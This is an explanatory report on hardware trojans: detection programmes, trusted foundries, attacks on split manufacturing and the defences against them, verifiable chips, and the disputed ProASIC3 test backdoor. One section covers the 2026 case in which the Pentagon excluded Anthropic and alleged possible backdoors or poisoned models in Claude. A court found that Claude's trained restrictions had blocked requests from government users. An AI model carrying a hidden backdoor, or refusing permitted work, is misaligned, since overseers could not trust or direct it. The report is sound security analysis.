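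In general, if b is the share of designs that attackers have altered, P_d the detection probability and P_fa the false-alarm probability, then

share of flags that are right = b × P_d ÷ (b × P_d + (1 − b) × P_fa)

| Designs altered | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

The test is the same in every row. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because a laboratory can measure how well a test performs but not how often foreign intelligence services tamper with chips. This is a problem for Collins's plan to give buyers a single number for trust.

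In the 1-in-1,000 case, a flag still raises the probability of tampering from 0.1% to 47%, which is ample reason to examine the design again. If a second test with the same error rates but independent errors also flags the design, the probability rises above 99%. A clean result from the first test alone lowers the probability to about 1 in 10,000.

DARPA's rates applied to single transistors, so at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a clean chip with 100,000 transistors would receive about 100 false flags. If errors were independent, a buyer who rejected every chip with a flag would reject practically all clean chips. To keep false alarms to 0.1% of whole chips under that rule, the rate per transistor would have to be about one in 100 million. A method that met the Phase I targets would therefore have given an analyst a list of places to examine, and someone would still have had to decide whether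 to accept the chip.

### IRIS and chips without a full design

TRUST required a trusted version of the design at some stage. Buyers of commercial processors have no such version, and DARPA began IRIS in 2010 to find out what inspectors could do with much less information. DARPA's *IRIS Test Article Generation* (2011), a contract notice, sets the aim of working out a chip's functions from the chip itself and determining "unambiguously" whether anyone had maliciously modified it. The agency wanted to do this without destroying the chip.

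Inspectors would first need images sharp enough to identify each transistor. They would then have to work out how the transistors connect, which DARPA's summary of IRIS describes as an NP-complete problem. No known method is guaranteed to solve every large case of such a problem quickly. Inspectors would then have to work out from the connections what the circuit does and compare that with whatever specification the buyer had.

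The "if and only if" problem is worse in IRIS. An added gate stands out in TRUST because the reference doesn't contain it, but IRIS inspectors have never seen any of the gates before. An undocumented test feature and a backdoor would both appear as functions missing from the specification. The inspectors might work out exactly what each one does and still not know who put it there or why, which made "unambiguously" a very ambitious standard.

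#### Predicting how long a chip will last

IRIS also aimed to predict a chip's useful life from a small number of samples. This matters for security because a trojan can make a chip wear out early, and because counterfeiters sell old chips as new.

Chips age in several known ways. In electromigration, current gradually moves the metal atoms in a wire until the wire breaks. The thin insulation inside a transistor can eventually fail. Heat, voltage and fast-moving electrons also change how readily a transistor switches.

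The simplest way to measure reliability is to run many chips and count the failures. But to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of chips will fail during a given period, a laboratory would have to test about 299 chips without a failure. That is expensive for buyers who order few chips, as the military often does. DARPA instead wanted researchers to model how chips age, so that they could measure a few chips carefully rather than count failures in many. The reliability work also involved stressing test chips, according to a DARPA announcement reprinted by Diálogo Américas.

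Such a model should work best when the whole batch ages the same way. If an attacker has weakened only some of the chips, or one wire that the laboratory doesn't measure, tests of a few samples could give a misleadingly good result.

DARPA again paid for a common set of test articles. Its award notice, *IRIS Test Article Generation* (2011), records a $14.9 million contract with the University of Southern California for chips, chip design files and FPGA design files.

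### What came of the programmes

Raytheon received a $10.7 million contract for the third phase of TRUST in February 2010, according to Defense Industry Daily. Since the phases had go/no-go targets, reaching the third suggests that contractors had met at least some of the earlier targets. But DARPA's public summaries of TRUST and IRIS don't include detection or false-alarm rates, so the targets for TRUST are much better evidence of what DARPA wanted than of what the contractors achieved.

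TRUST left behind software that military researchers could study. In a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *Exploration of Digital Circuits and Transistor-Level Testing in the DARPA TRUST Program*, Tatum (2015) looked for weaknesses in the software. He compared netlists taken from circuit diagrams with netlists taken from layouts, and varied the length and width of the wire between two inverters. He concluded that the TRUST tools, which worked at the level of gates, did not check such wiring effectively. He also found that they overlooked parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of charge in a circuit, which can make a manufactured chip fail.

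His circuits were tiny, so the thesis is weak evidence of how often the tools would miss a real trojan. But it identifies a type of change that a comparison of gates can miss. For example, a foundry could shorten a chip's life by making a wire thinner, without adding or removing a gate.

Tatum also describes Collins's adder example as the programme's first experiment, but Collins presented it to illustrate the scoring, months before the first contracts. It therefore isn't evidence that anyone detected two rogue transistors in a real chip.

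IRIS produced at least one working instrument. DARPA (2014) announced that SRI International, a research institute, had delivered a scanning optical microscope to a Navy laboratory in Crane, Indiana. The microscope scans a chip with a very narrow infrared laser beam and reveals how the chip is built and how its circuits work, without destroying it. The laboratory planned to use it on suspect chips, including some that police had seized. DARPA says the beam probes circuits "at nanometer levels", but doesn't give the smallest feature the microscope can resolve.

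Ten weeks later, DARPA (2014) reported that Navy and Air Force researchers were sharing their equipment through a "virtual lab", and that a non-destructive laser technique had helped them find and correct a fault in a chip's design. This shows the equipment was useful on a real chip, but it is weaker evidence that the equipment could find trojans, because nobody had tried to hide the fault. Research continued for several more years, and Arizona Board of Regents' *Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS) Phase III* lists a grant that ran until May 2018.

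DARPA's next programme, SHIELD, concentrated on counterfeits, a more familiar problem than trojans. Tatum cites a press report that four counterfeit chips were found in the flight computer of an F-15 fighter. A talk by DARPA (2018) gives the example of a Joint Strike Fighter component that changes hands 15 times before installation, and each exchange is an opportunity to substitute a fake. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* describes a plan to combine encryption, sensors and short-range wireless communication so that counterfeiting would no longer be worth the cost. But SHIELD would do little about a foundry that altered the genuine chip.

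By 2021, DARPA had a programme called SHEATH to look for implants added in the supply chain, according to RSA Conference's *Keith Rebello*. This suggests that the agency did not consider detection a solved problem.

DARPA also put more effort into prevention. DARPA (2020) described a programme called AISS, which aims to automate building defences into a chip's design and reuses technology from SHIELD. In 2008, Wilt and colleagues had proposed scoring a preventive defence by the chance that it stops a trojan from working and the chance that it spoils a good design. They also warned that making a design confusing might stop a criminal but not a nation, so a defence should depend on something that even a nation can't do, such as factoring very large numbers.

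## Trusted foundries and split manufacturing

A buyer can control who makes a chip instead of searching the finished chip for trojans. The US government has done this since 2004, when the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) started the Trusted Foundry programme. Until then, the NSA had run its own chip factory. According to the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016), the proceedings of a three-day workshop, the agency decided to buy access to a commercial factory instead of modernising its own.

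### How the Trusted Foundry programme worked

A new NSA office managed a contract with IBM that gave the whole government access to IBM's factories. The office also combined orders from different military projects, most of which needed only small numbers of chips. In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak (2015) told Congress on behalf of the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, that IBM was the only US-based company able to supply the leading-edge chips the military needed. At the time, that meant chips with features of 90 nanometres or smaller.

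In 2006 the Pentagon extended the programme to companies with older technology. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon organisation that specialises in chips, helped set the criteria for accrediting these companies. By August 2014 the programme had 64 trusted suppliers, of which 16, including IBM, could manufacture chips.

DMEA accredits suppliers, not individual chips. The site and its staff need security clearances, and the supplier must control the design files, masks, wafers and finished chips at every step so that nobody can alter or swap them. These checks guard against the kind of attacker Dorschel and colleagues had in mind, a single person with access to the layout file. That person could swap cells without help, and the factory's normal process would carry the change through to the chip. A clearance makes it less likely that a dishonest person has that access,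 but it doesn't reveal what a cleared employee has done.

Accreditation therefore lowers the share of designs that attackers alter, but it doesn't make tests any better at finding the altered ones, so a larger share of flags are false alarms. If accreditation cut the share of altered designs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 47% to 0.9% with the test described in the previous section. Inspectors at a trusted foundry might then stop taking flags seriously.

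DoD Instruction 5200.44, issued in 2012, requires military projects to use accredited suppliers for the design, manufacture and packaging of application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips made for one particular use.

### Where the programme fell short

The rule doesn't apply to ordinary commercial chips, which make up most of the microelectronics in critical military systems. The owners of purchased subsystems also rarely tell the Pentagon where their parts came from. At the workshop, a speaker from the Air Force's investigations office gave examples of unspecified parts doing some of the most critical jobs, such as generating random numbers.

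Even where the rule applied, project offices didn't always follow it. Workshop participants described officials who had heard of the instruction but didn't know what it required, and one participant complained of lax enforcement.

The military also needs chips that commercial companies don't want to make. Consumer electronics firms buy in large volumes and switch to new parts quickly, while a weapon may stay in service for decades. When the original manufacturer stops making a part, the military has to buy it elsewhere. According to the National Academies proceedings, more than half of the Air Force's replacement parts came from unofficial resellers, known as the grey market, and a trusted foundry can't vouch for those parts.

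For the most advanced chips, the programme depended on IBM alone. In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with foreign owners, and completed the transfer in July 2015. The Potomac Institute, a policy research organisation, reports that the Pentagon had just agreed a second ten-year contract with IBM, running from 2014 to 2023 in one-year options. After a review of the national security risks, GlobalFoundries formed a separate US subsidiary, which signed a special security agreement while officials arranged to transfer the contract.

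The Pentagon's assurance depended on a particular owner and its staff, so a commercial sale put it in doubt even though nobody had tampered with a chip and the same factories kept running. Mak found that the Pentagon's strategy had addressed the risks of malicious content getting into chips and secrets getting out, but not the risk of relying on one supplier. There was no near-term alternative. The other accredited suppliers had seen little use, mainly because they didn't offer the same technology.

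The trusted factories also fell behind commercial ones. Merritt (2017), in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*, reported that the trusted foundry offered nothing smaller than 32 nanometres. Commercial foundries were by then making 10-nanometre chips, so military designers could not get the most modern chips from a trusted source.

### Assurance without a trusted factory

The Pentagon began looking for ways to use factories it did not trust. At the 2016 workshop, an official described plans to buy masks from a trusted commercial supplier, improve the government's ability to test chips, and develop alternatives to the trusted foundry. By 2017 the Pentagon aimed to make any foundry usable for classified ASICs and to have access to several leading-edge factories by 2019. The NSA had meanwhile handed its programme office to DMEA and planned to rely on its own testing and verification.

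Defence officials came to call this approach quantifiable assurance. They collect evidence about the chip itself, such as design checks, factory records and measurements of samples, and estimate the remaining risk, rather than accepting the chip because an accredited company made it. This is close to what Collins wanted from DARPA's TRUST programme. The approach can cover commercial factories and still works when one of them changes owners. But the estimate depends on the quality of the evidence, and the experiments on A2 and on lookalike cells show that some trojans have very few measurable effects.

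The older approach has survived alongside it. In September 2023 the Pentagon gave GlobalFoundries another ten-year contract, with a first payment of $17.3 million and a ceiling of $3.1 billion, according to Shen's *GF secures US$3.1 billion, 10-year contract from US government*. In a statement in I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*, the company said that this was its third such contract in a row and that it holds the highest level of accreditation, Category 1A. In 2026 the Pentagon still has a trusted foundry, but not one that makes the most advanced chips, because GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7-nanometre chips in 2018.

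### Splitting a chip between two factories

Split manufacturing is a compromise between the two approaches. An advanced but untrusted factory makes the chip's transistors, and a trusted factory adds some or all of the wiring. The trusted factory can be older and cheaper because the upper layers of wiring are much coarser than the transistors.

A one-bit adder is small enough to show how this works. It adds three bits, A, B and C, and produces a sum and a carry using five gates:

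- P = A XOR B
- Sum = P XOR C
- Q = A AND B
- R = P AND C
- Carry = Q OR R

The design house prepares the complete layout as usual and then proceeds as follows.

1. It chooses a layer of wiring at which to divide the layout file. Suppose that all ten wires leading into the adder's gates lie above that layer.
2. It sends the lower part of the file to the untrusted factory, which makes the five gates. Each gate's inputs and output end in bare metal contacts.
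3. The wafers go to the trusted factory, which holds the upper part of the file. It adds the ten wires and completes the chip.
4. The design house tests the finished chips.

The untrusted factory sees two XOR gates, two AND gates and an OR gate, but not how they connect. Each of the ten gate inputs could come from any of eight sources (A, B, C or the output of one of the five gates). That gives 8^10, or about a billion, combinations, although many of them make no sense as circuits.

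Split manufacturing would be a serious obstacle to the attacks described earlier. Yang and colleagues found the wires for A2 by simulating the whole circuit, which an attacker can't do if the connections are missing. An attacker who wants to swap an XOR cell for its lookalike also has to know which of the thousands to choose. But an attacker who only wants chips to fail early can weaken transistors almost anywhere without understanding the circuit.

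The design house also must decide how low to make the split. A lower split hides more of the wiring, as speakers told the 2016 workshop, but the trusted factory then has to make finer wires and line them up with much smaller contacts. If the trusted factory has to be nearly as advanced as the untrusted one, little of the saving remains. The two companies have to agree on how to handle each other's wafers and on who pays when a finished wafer doesn't work.

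IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started its Trusted Integrated Chips programme in 2011 to develop this method. The programme's manager, Carl McCants, presented it at the workshop. The chief engineer of the Air Force's space centre said there that his organisation was considering split manufacturing in case it lost the trusted foundry.

### Guessing the missing wires

The attacker's task is much easier than trying all billion combinations, because design software places connected gates close together to keep wires short. Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri exploited this placement in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (2013). Their proximity attack joins each loose contact to the nearest one that could plausibly be its partner, and it correctly restored 96% of the missing connections.

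Even so, an attacker who guesses 96% of connections correctly will seldom recover a whole circuit. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting every wire right would be about 66% for the ten wires in the adder and less than 2% for 100 wires. Those odds may be enough to stop someone from copying the design, but a trojan's author needs far fewer wires, perhaps only the few around the privilege bit.

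Rajendran and colleagues proposed a defence that swaps some of the contacts, so that the nearest partner is often the wrong one. They chose the swaps to make about half of the reconstructed circuit's output bits wrong. Half is ideal because an attacker could correct a circuit whose outputs were always wrong by inverting them.

The attack worked so well partly because the test circuits were small benchmarks divided into blocks, and the missing wires ran between the blocks. Magaña, Shi and Davoodi tried larger designs, with millions of wires in nine layers, in *Are Proximity Attacks a Threat to the Security of Split Manufacturing of Integrated Circuits?* (2016). A simple nearest-partner attack seldom got more than 5% of the connections right. Design software tends to use the upper layers for long wires, so in a large chip the right partner may be far away, with many other contacts in between.

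Their result is only partly reassuring, because they also built a better attack. It used information about how software routes wires to shortlist candidates for each contact, and the right one was often among them. A foundry could use such a list to decide where to look more closely.

Attacks and defences have both improved since. In *The Cat and Mouse in Split Manufacturing* (2016), Wang and colleagues matched all the contacts at once instead of one at a time, so that a good guess in one place helped to rule out bad ones elsewhere. In *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2019), Li and colleagues trained a neural network on the positions of gates and the visible stubs of wires. On the same benchmarks, their attack took less than 1% of the time that Wang's did, and was 1.21 times as accurate when the chip was split above the lowest layer of wiring and 1.12 times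 as accurate when it was split above the third.

The most thorough defence is to give the software the wrong circuit. In *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* (2018), Patnaik and colleagues altered the circuit at random, had the software place and wire the altered version, then restored the correct connections in the upper layers. The positions of the gates therefore reflect the altered circuit, and the best attacks of the time recovered none of the protected connections. But the defence makes some wires longer, which slows the chip and increases its power use. Like the detectors of design trojans, it has been tested only against attacks that its creators knew about.

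### Hiding a gate among lookalikes

Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues wanted a guarantee that didn't depend on any particular attack. In *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing for Obfuscation* (2013), they assume the attacker has the complete netlist, perhaps stolen from the design house. The attacker knows which gate to alter but still has to find it on the wafer.

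A layout is k-secure if every gate in the netlist could be any of at least k gates on the wafer, given the wires that the untrusted factory can see. An attacker who picks one of these candidates has at most a 1 in k chance of altering the right gate. Altering all of them would work, but would require a larger trojan that is easier to detect.

The adder above can't be 2-secure, because it has only one OR gate. But Q and R are never both 1, so an XOR gate can replace the OR gate without changing the result. The chip then has three XOR gates and two AND gates. If the trusted factory adds all the wires, each gate has at least one lookalike, so the layout is 2-secure.

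Leaving even one wire visible would defeat this protection. Only one XOR gate in the netlist feeds another XOR gate, so an attacker who sees the wire between them can identify both. Each of the other three wires between gates also reveals at least one gate, as do the six wires from the inputs if the attacker can tell which input is which. The design house therefore has to hide all ten wires, and even then an attacker looking for a particular AND gate has a 50% chance of picking the right one.

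Large circuits contain many copies of each gate, so they can reach higher values of k while leaving some wires visible. Hiding the other wires still adds considerable overhead. Each hidden wire has to run up to the trusted layers and back. The software also can't place connected gates close together, since that would help a proximity attack, so the wires get longer and the chip becomes larger, slower and less efficient. Imeson and colleagues found this trade-off between security and overhead throughout their benchmark circuits. The overhead makes the method more suitable for an encryption circuit or a privilege check than for a whole processor.

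### Checking an untrusted chip's work

A buyer can also let an untrusted factory make a complete chip and then check every answer the chip gives. Wahby, Howald and colleagues proposed this in *Verifiable ASICs* (2016). In their system, Zebra, a fast chip from an untrusted factory does the computation and produces a proof that the answer is correct, and a slow chip from a trusted factory checks the proof. Checking the proof has to take much less work than doing the computation, because otherwise the trusted chip could do the computation itself.

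This is possible because of a method called the sum-check protocol. Suppose the fast chip has to add up the values of

g(x, y) = 2x + xy + 3y

over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the correct total is 11. The trusted chip checks it in three steps.

1. The fast chip adds up g over both values of y and sends the result as a formula, s(x) = 5x + 3. The trusted chip confirms that s(0) + s(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
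2. The trusted chip picks a random number for x, say 7, and works out that s(7) = 38. The fast chip then sends g with x fixed at 7, which is t(y) = 10y + 14. The trusted chip confirms that t(0) + t(1) = 14 + 24 = 38.
3. The trusted chip picks a random number for y, say 5, and works out that t(5) = 64. It then calculates g(7, 5) itself and gets 14 + 35 + 15 = 64, which matches.

Suppose a trojan makes the fast chip report a total of 12. To pass the first check, the chip has to send a false formula, such as 6x + 3. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula gives the right value for at most one x. For any other x, the fast chip would have to send another false formula to hide the error, and the final calculation would almost certainly expose it. If the trusted chip picks from 2^61 numbers, a false total has at most about two chances in 2^61 of passing.

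With four cases, the trusted chip saves no work. But with 30 variables instead of two, the fast chip has to add up about a billion cases, while the trusted chip needs only 30 rounds and one calculation of g. Zebra applies this idea to each layer of a larger computation.

Unlike the tests in the earlier sections, this method works equally well however rare the trigger is. The trusted chip checks the answers the buyer uses, so even if a trojan stays dormant for ten years until one particular input triggers it, its output will fail the check. The buyer also doesn't need a golden chip or a photograph.

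This approach requires the fast chip to do a great deal of extra work. Wahby and colleagues based their estimates on a trusted 350-nanometre process and an untrusted 7-nanometre one, a gap of roughly two decades. For some computations, including one used in encryption, the pair of chips matched or beat a trusted chip working alone. The researchers designed and simulated the chips but did not manufacture them. Their comparison also left out the work of preparing the trusted chip's random challenges in advance. In *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (2017), Wahby and colleagues included that work and found that the approach is still worthwhile for computations that repeat the same steps on many pieces of data.

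Ordinary processors don't work like that, since their programs branch and jump around in memory. A proof that the chip's answer is right also doesn't stop a trojan from leaking a key by radio or shutting the chip down.

Siddharth Garg spent years working on defences against hardware trojans, co-writing the k-security paper and *Verifiable ASICs*, before he wrote *BadNets* with two co-authors.

### When suppliers cooperate

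Split manufacturing fails if the two factories share information, because together they hold the whole layout. If each factory independently had a 1 in 100 chance of employing someone who would help an attacker, both would employ such a person in only 1 case in 10,000. But an intelligence service that recruits someone at the untrusted factory has good reason to recruit at the other too, so the true figure could be much closer to 1 in 100.

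The untrusted factory may not need a partner there. Anyone who gets hold of a finished chip can strip it and photograph the upper wiring, so the factory could leave the first batch clean, study a finished chip from it, and alter the second batch.

Cooperation also makes other attacks easier. Finding the right wires in an unfamiliar layout was the hardest part of A2, and an accomplice at the design house could tell the foundry where they are. A seller of blocks could also include a harmless-looking comparator whose output affects nothing important, and an accomplice at the foundry could connect it to the privilege bit. Someone reading the code would find no payload, and the foundry would add only a short wire.

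Most of the research covered so far assumes that only one party is dishonest. The white paper on collusion by Rekhi and colleagues, published in October 2025, drops this assumption. It proposes a way to score how severe a threat becomes when people at different stages work together, so that a company can decide which combinations justify the cost of a defence. Like the single number for trust that DARPA wanted, these scores can't measure how likely an attack is.

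### The supply-chain-risk laws and Anthropic

Congress also gave the Pentagon power to exclude suppliers it considers dangerous. In 2026 the Pentagon used that power against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, and two courts disagreed about whether the laws covered the case.

Both laws define a "supply chain risk" in terms that fit a hardware trojan.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
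|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
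| Ruling in 2026 | Designation unlawful (27 August) | Exclusion lawful (25 September) |

The older law is directly linked to trusted foundries. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the Pentagon implemented the law through Instruction 5200.44, which also requires accredited suppliers for ASICs. The instruction describes the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A 2010 Senate report mentions counterfeits and malicious code.

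The dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply-chain risk, and the formal decision under both laws followed on 3 March.

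#### Whether anyone alleged an implant

The Pentagon came closest to alleging an implant in a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Claude was a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors", and that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a military operation. He did not claim that anyone had found a backdoor. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found nothing in the government's records to explain how a backdoor would work.

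Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The model's weights stay fixed, and an update means replacing the whole model. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before use. The government then changed its argument, saying its real concern was that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" model in future. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other black-box AI model.

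Anthropic's evidence addresses the fear of a remote off switch better than the fear of a backdoor, because a backdoor installed during training would need no further access, and tests could easily miss its trigger. But that is true of every company's models. Lin made a similar point when she wrote that many of the Pentagon's suppliers could add unwanted functions through an update if they wished. The government had shown no reason to suspect Anthropic in particular, apart from the company's public criticism and its position in the negotiations.

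#### Two rulings

Lin ruled that the older law deals with covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair hearing.

Challenges under the newer law go straight to a federal appeals court, which reached the opposite result by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute about a military operation overseas had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. He rejected the free-speech claim because he thought the Pentagon had acted in response to Anthropic's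 refusal to accept a contract term, not its opinions.

The result depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with no need for a bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that ordinary licence terms could now count as a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to different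 threats.

The rulings are less contradictory than they look, because "any person" who might "manipulate" a product is a much wider category than an "adversary" who might "subvert" one. On the majority's reading, though, the newer law covers restrictions a supplier has publicly announced. A hardware trojan is dangerous because the buyer doesn't know about it, whereas Anthropic's restrictions were negotiated over for months and could be found without inspection.

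The exclusion under the newer law remains in force. The appeals court refused to suspend it in April, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The full court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

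## Disputed backdoors in chips on the market

Nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in a commercial chip. Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, writes that research on trojans rests on assumptions because nobody has reported a real incident. HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers, describes practical cases as "not conclusively documented". Some people have made public accusations, but those who retell them often treat three different things as one.

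| What someone added | Is it in the design house's layout file? | Public cases |
|---|---|---|
| A foundry's change to a chip | No | None confirmed |
| A chip maker's own undocumented function | Yes | ProASIC3 (function found, purpose disputed); Nvidia H20 (alleged) |
| An extra component on a circuit board | No, because the chips themselves are unchanged | Supermicro servers (alleged) |

*ATTRITION* (2022), a paper on attacking trojan detectors, shows how easily a disputed backdoor in a commercial chip can be grouped with trojans built for research. It lists the ProASIC3 among hardware trojans that researchers have "discovered and demonstrated" in silicon, alongside A2, which its inventors built themselves.

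### The hidden key in the ProASIC3

The ProASIC3 is an FPGA that the American company Actel designed in 2002 and released in 2005. Microsemi bought Actel in 2010. Many FPGAs load their configuration from a separate memory chip, where a thief can try to copy it. The ProASIC3 keeps its configuration inside the chip, and Actel told customers that the chip had no readback function, so nobody could read the configuration back by any method. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, reported that the chip did have a readback function, which a secret key helped to unlock.

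Skorobogatov and Woods worked through the chip's JTAG port, a standard connection for testing and programming chips. A user sends the port a numbered command, sometimes followed by data. Actel didn't publish the commands, but its design software produced programming files with meaningful names in them, so they could learn the ordinary commands from those files. They then tried the command numbers that the files never used and measured the length of the data register behind each one. Many registers were not one bit long, which meant that the chip used those commands for something. Some of the registers couldn't be changed and held values unique to each chip, which suggested that the factory had written and locked them.

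Next they recorded the chip's power use during each command to work out what the commands did. One of the unlisted commands required a 128-bit key. Power use can sometimes reveal whether part of a guessed key is right, but Actel's designers had suppressed this leak so well that, with an ordinary oscilloscope, Skorobogatov and Woods would have seen a difference only when 32 consecutive bits of a guess were correct. At 15 seconds per guess, trying all 2^32 combinations would have taken about 2,000 years.

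They used a purpose-built device instead, with parts costing less than $100. It compares each power signal with the one before it, and it measures a band of frequencies 10,000 times narrower than the oscilloscope's. Electronic noise grows with the square root of the bandwidth, so the narrower band alone cuts the noise by a factor of about 100. According to the slides for Skorobogatov and Woods' conference talk, extracting the key takes 32 hours.

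A tester who fed the chip random keys would never have found this function. Skorobogatov and Woods found it because the command that required the key behaved differently from an unused command, even without the key. The comparator described at the start of this report shows no such difference until someone divides the right pair of numbers. Skorobogatov and Woods write that a slightly altered scan could also find trojans, but they didn't demonstrate this.

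According to the slides, the key opened a factory test and debugging mode but did not by itself allow readback. The researchers first had to work out what the bits in several control registers did. After that, they could copy a customer's design, replace the chip's keys or permanently damage the chip.

They even recovered a design from a chip they had erased. Erasing flash memory leaves a slight trace of the old charge in each cell, and the hidden registers control the voltage at which the chip reads a cell as 0 or 1. By setting that voltage between the levels of cells that had held 0 and cells that had held 1, they recovered 99% of the bits, and a slower method recovered all of them. A military user who relied on erasure to protect designs in captured equipment would therefore have had less protection than expected.

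The danger to most users was smaller than the paper's title suggests. An attacker needs access to the JTAG port. Skorobogatov writes in *Research project*, his log of the work, that many systems connect this port to a network for updates, but he and Woods did not demonstrate a remote attack. They tested an industrial version of the chip because military versions aren't on public sale, although he says all versions share the same silicon design. They had also extracted a complete design in a week without the hidden key, by exploiting weaknesses in the chip's encryption.

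### A backdoor or a test facility

Skorobogatov and Woods concluded that the function was deliberate. The key was as well protected as the customer's own passkey, and a designer would be unlikely to give that much protection to a circuit left in by mistake. They also searched the files of Actel's free design software for the name of one of the chip's security fuses and found traces of the function there.

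This is good evidence that Actel designed the function, and it counts against a foundry having added it, since a foundry had no control over Actel's software. It is much weaker evidence of malice. A company that wanted to keep outsiders away from its test circuits would also protect them with a strong key. A saboteur would also have good reason not to leave traces in software that every customer could download.

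Microsemi replied on 31 May 2012 that it had "not been able to confirm or deny" the findings, according to Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip*. Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, quotes more of the exchange, in which Microsemi said that the researchers were describing an internal facility for factory tests and failure analysis, which it had disabled in all shipped devices. The company said that only a customer's passcode could open the facility on a chip that the customer had programmed, and that the highest security setting disabled passcode access too.

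Skorobogatov and Woods answered that one key worked for every ProASIC3 and for three related product lines, Igloo, Fusion and SmartFusion. Customers could also require their own passcode, but only by setting a fuse that Actel hadn't told them about, and the passcode was vulnerable to the same power analysis. The highest security setting, a permanent lock, had physical weaknesses.

Robert Graham, a security researcher, criticised both sides in Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012). In his view, Microsemi had ignored the main finding, that outsiders had read back a configuration the company had called unreadable, and the researchers hadn't shown that customers were unable to turn the function off. He suspected that the chips had several levels of security and that many customers unknowingly used a lower one, in which case both accounts could be largely true.

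By September, Skorobogatov had reported that Microsemi reviewed the findings with him and confirmed that the circuit was the factory test interface. He still called it a backdoor, citing a dictionary that defines the word as any undocumented way into a computer or its data. Under that definition, a test interface with an undisclosed key is a backdoor whatever its designers intended. A hardware trojan also has to be malicious, and nobody has shown that this interface was.

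#### How China came into it

Many people first heard of the chip as a Chinese backdoor in American weapons. An early draft of the paper became public by accident on 28 May 2012, after someone posted a link on Reddit. The paper doesn't accuse China, and Skorobogatov protested that he and Woods never had. But an earlier letter to government officials, which he published in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, encouraged the misunderstanding. It opens with British fears about Chinese spy equipment, describes "an American military chip" made in China, and says that "the manufacturer" inserted the backdoor. It also asks for more funding. Woods worked for Quo Vadis Labs, which owned the scanning technique, so the researchers had a commercial interest in an alarming result, though that doesn't make the readback finding wrong.

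Graham thought it highly improbable that a foundry had added such a complex function. He considered it more feasible that a foundry had switched the test function back on, if Actel had included it and then disabled it with a single bit. Re-enabling this otherwise harmless function would be a real foundry attack, but nobody has produced evidence that it happened.

#### Why the silicon could not settle intent

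The slides list trojans, backdoors and undocumented test features, but say that an outside attacker can't distinguish between them. A better microscope wouldn't have helped, because the same gates that let an engineer diagnose a faulty chip can also let a spy copy a customer's design.

Comparing the chip with Actel's layout file could have shown where the function was added, but not why. If the function was in the chip but missing from the file, someone at the foundry had probably added it. If it was in both, as traces in Actel's software suggest, the foundry was not the source. To learn why Actel wanted the function, an investigator would need evidence about people, such as the designers' instructions, a list of who held the key, and any record of someone using it on a customer's chip. None of this is public. Inspectors of neural networks have a related difficulty in establishing intent,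 because a network can respond to triggers that nobody planted.

### The Supermicro report

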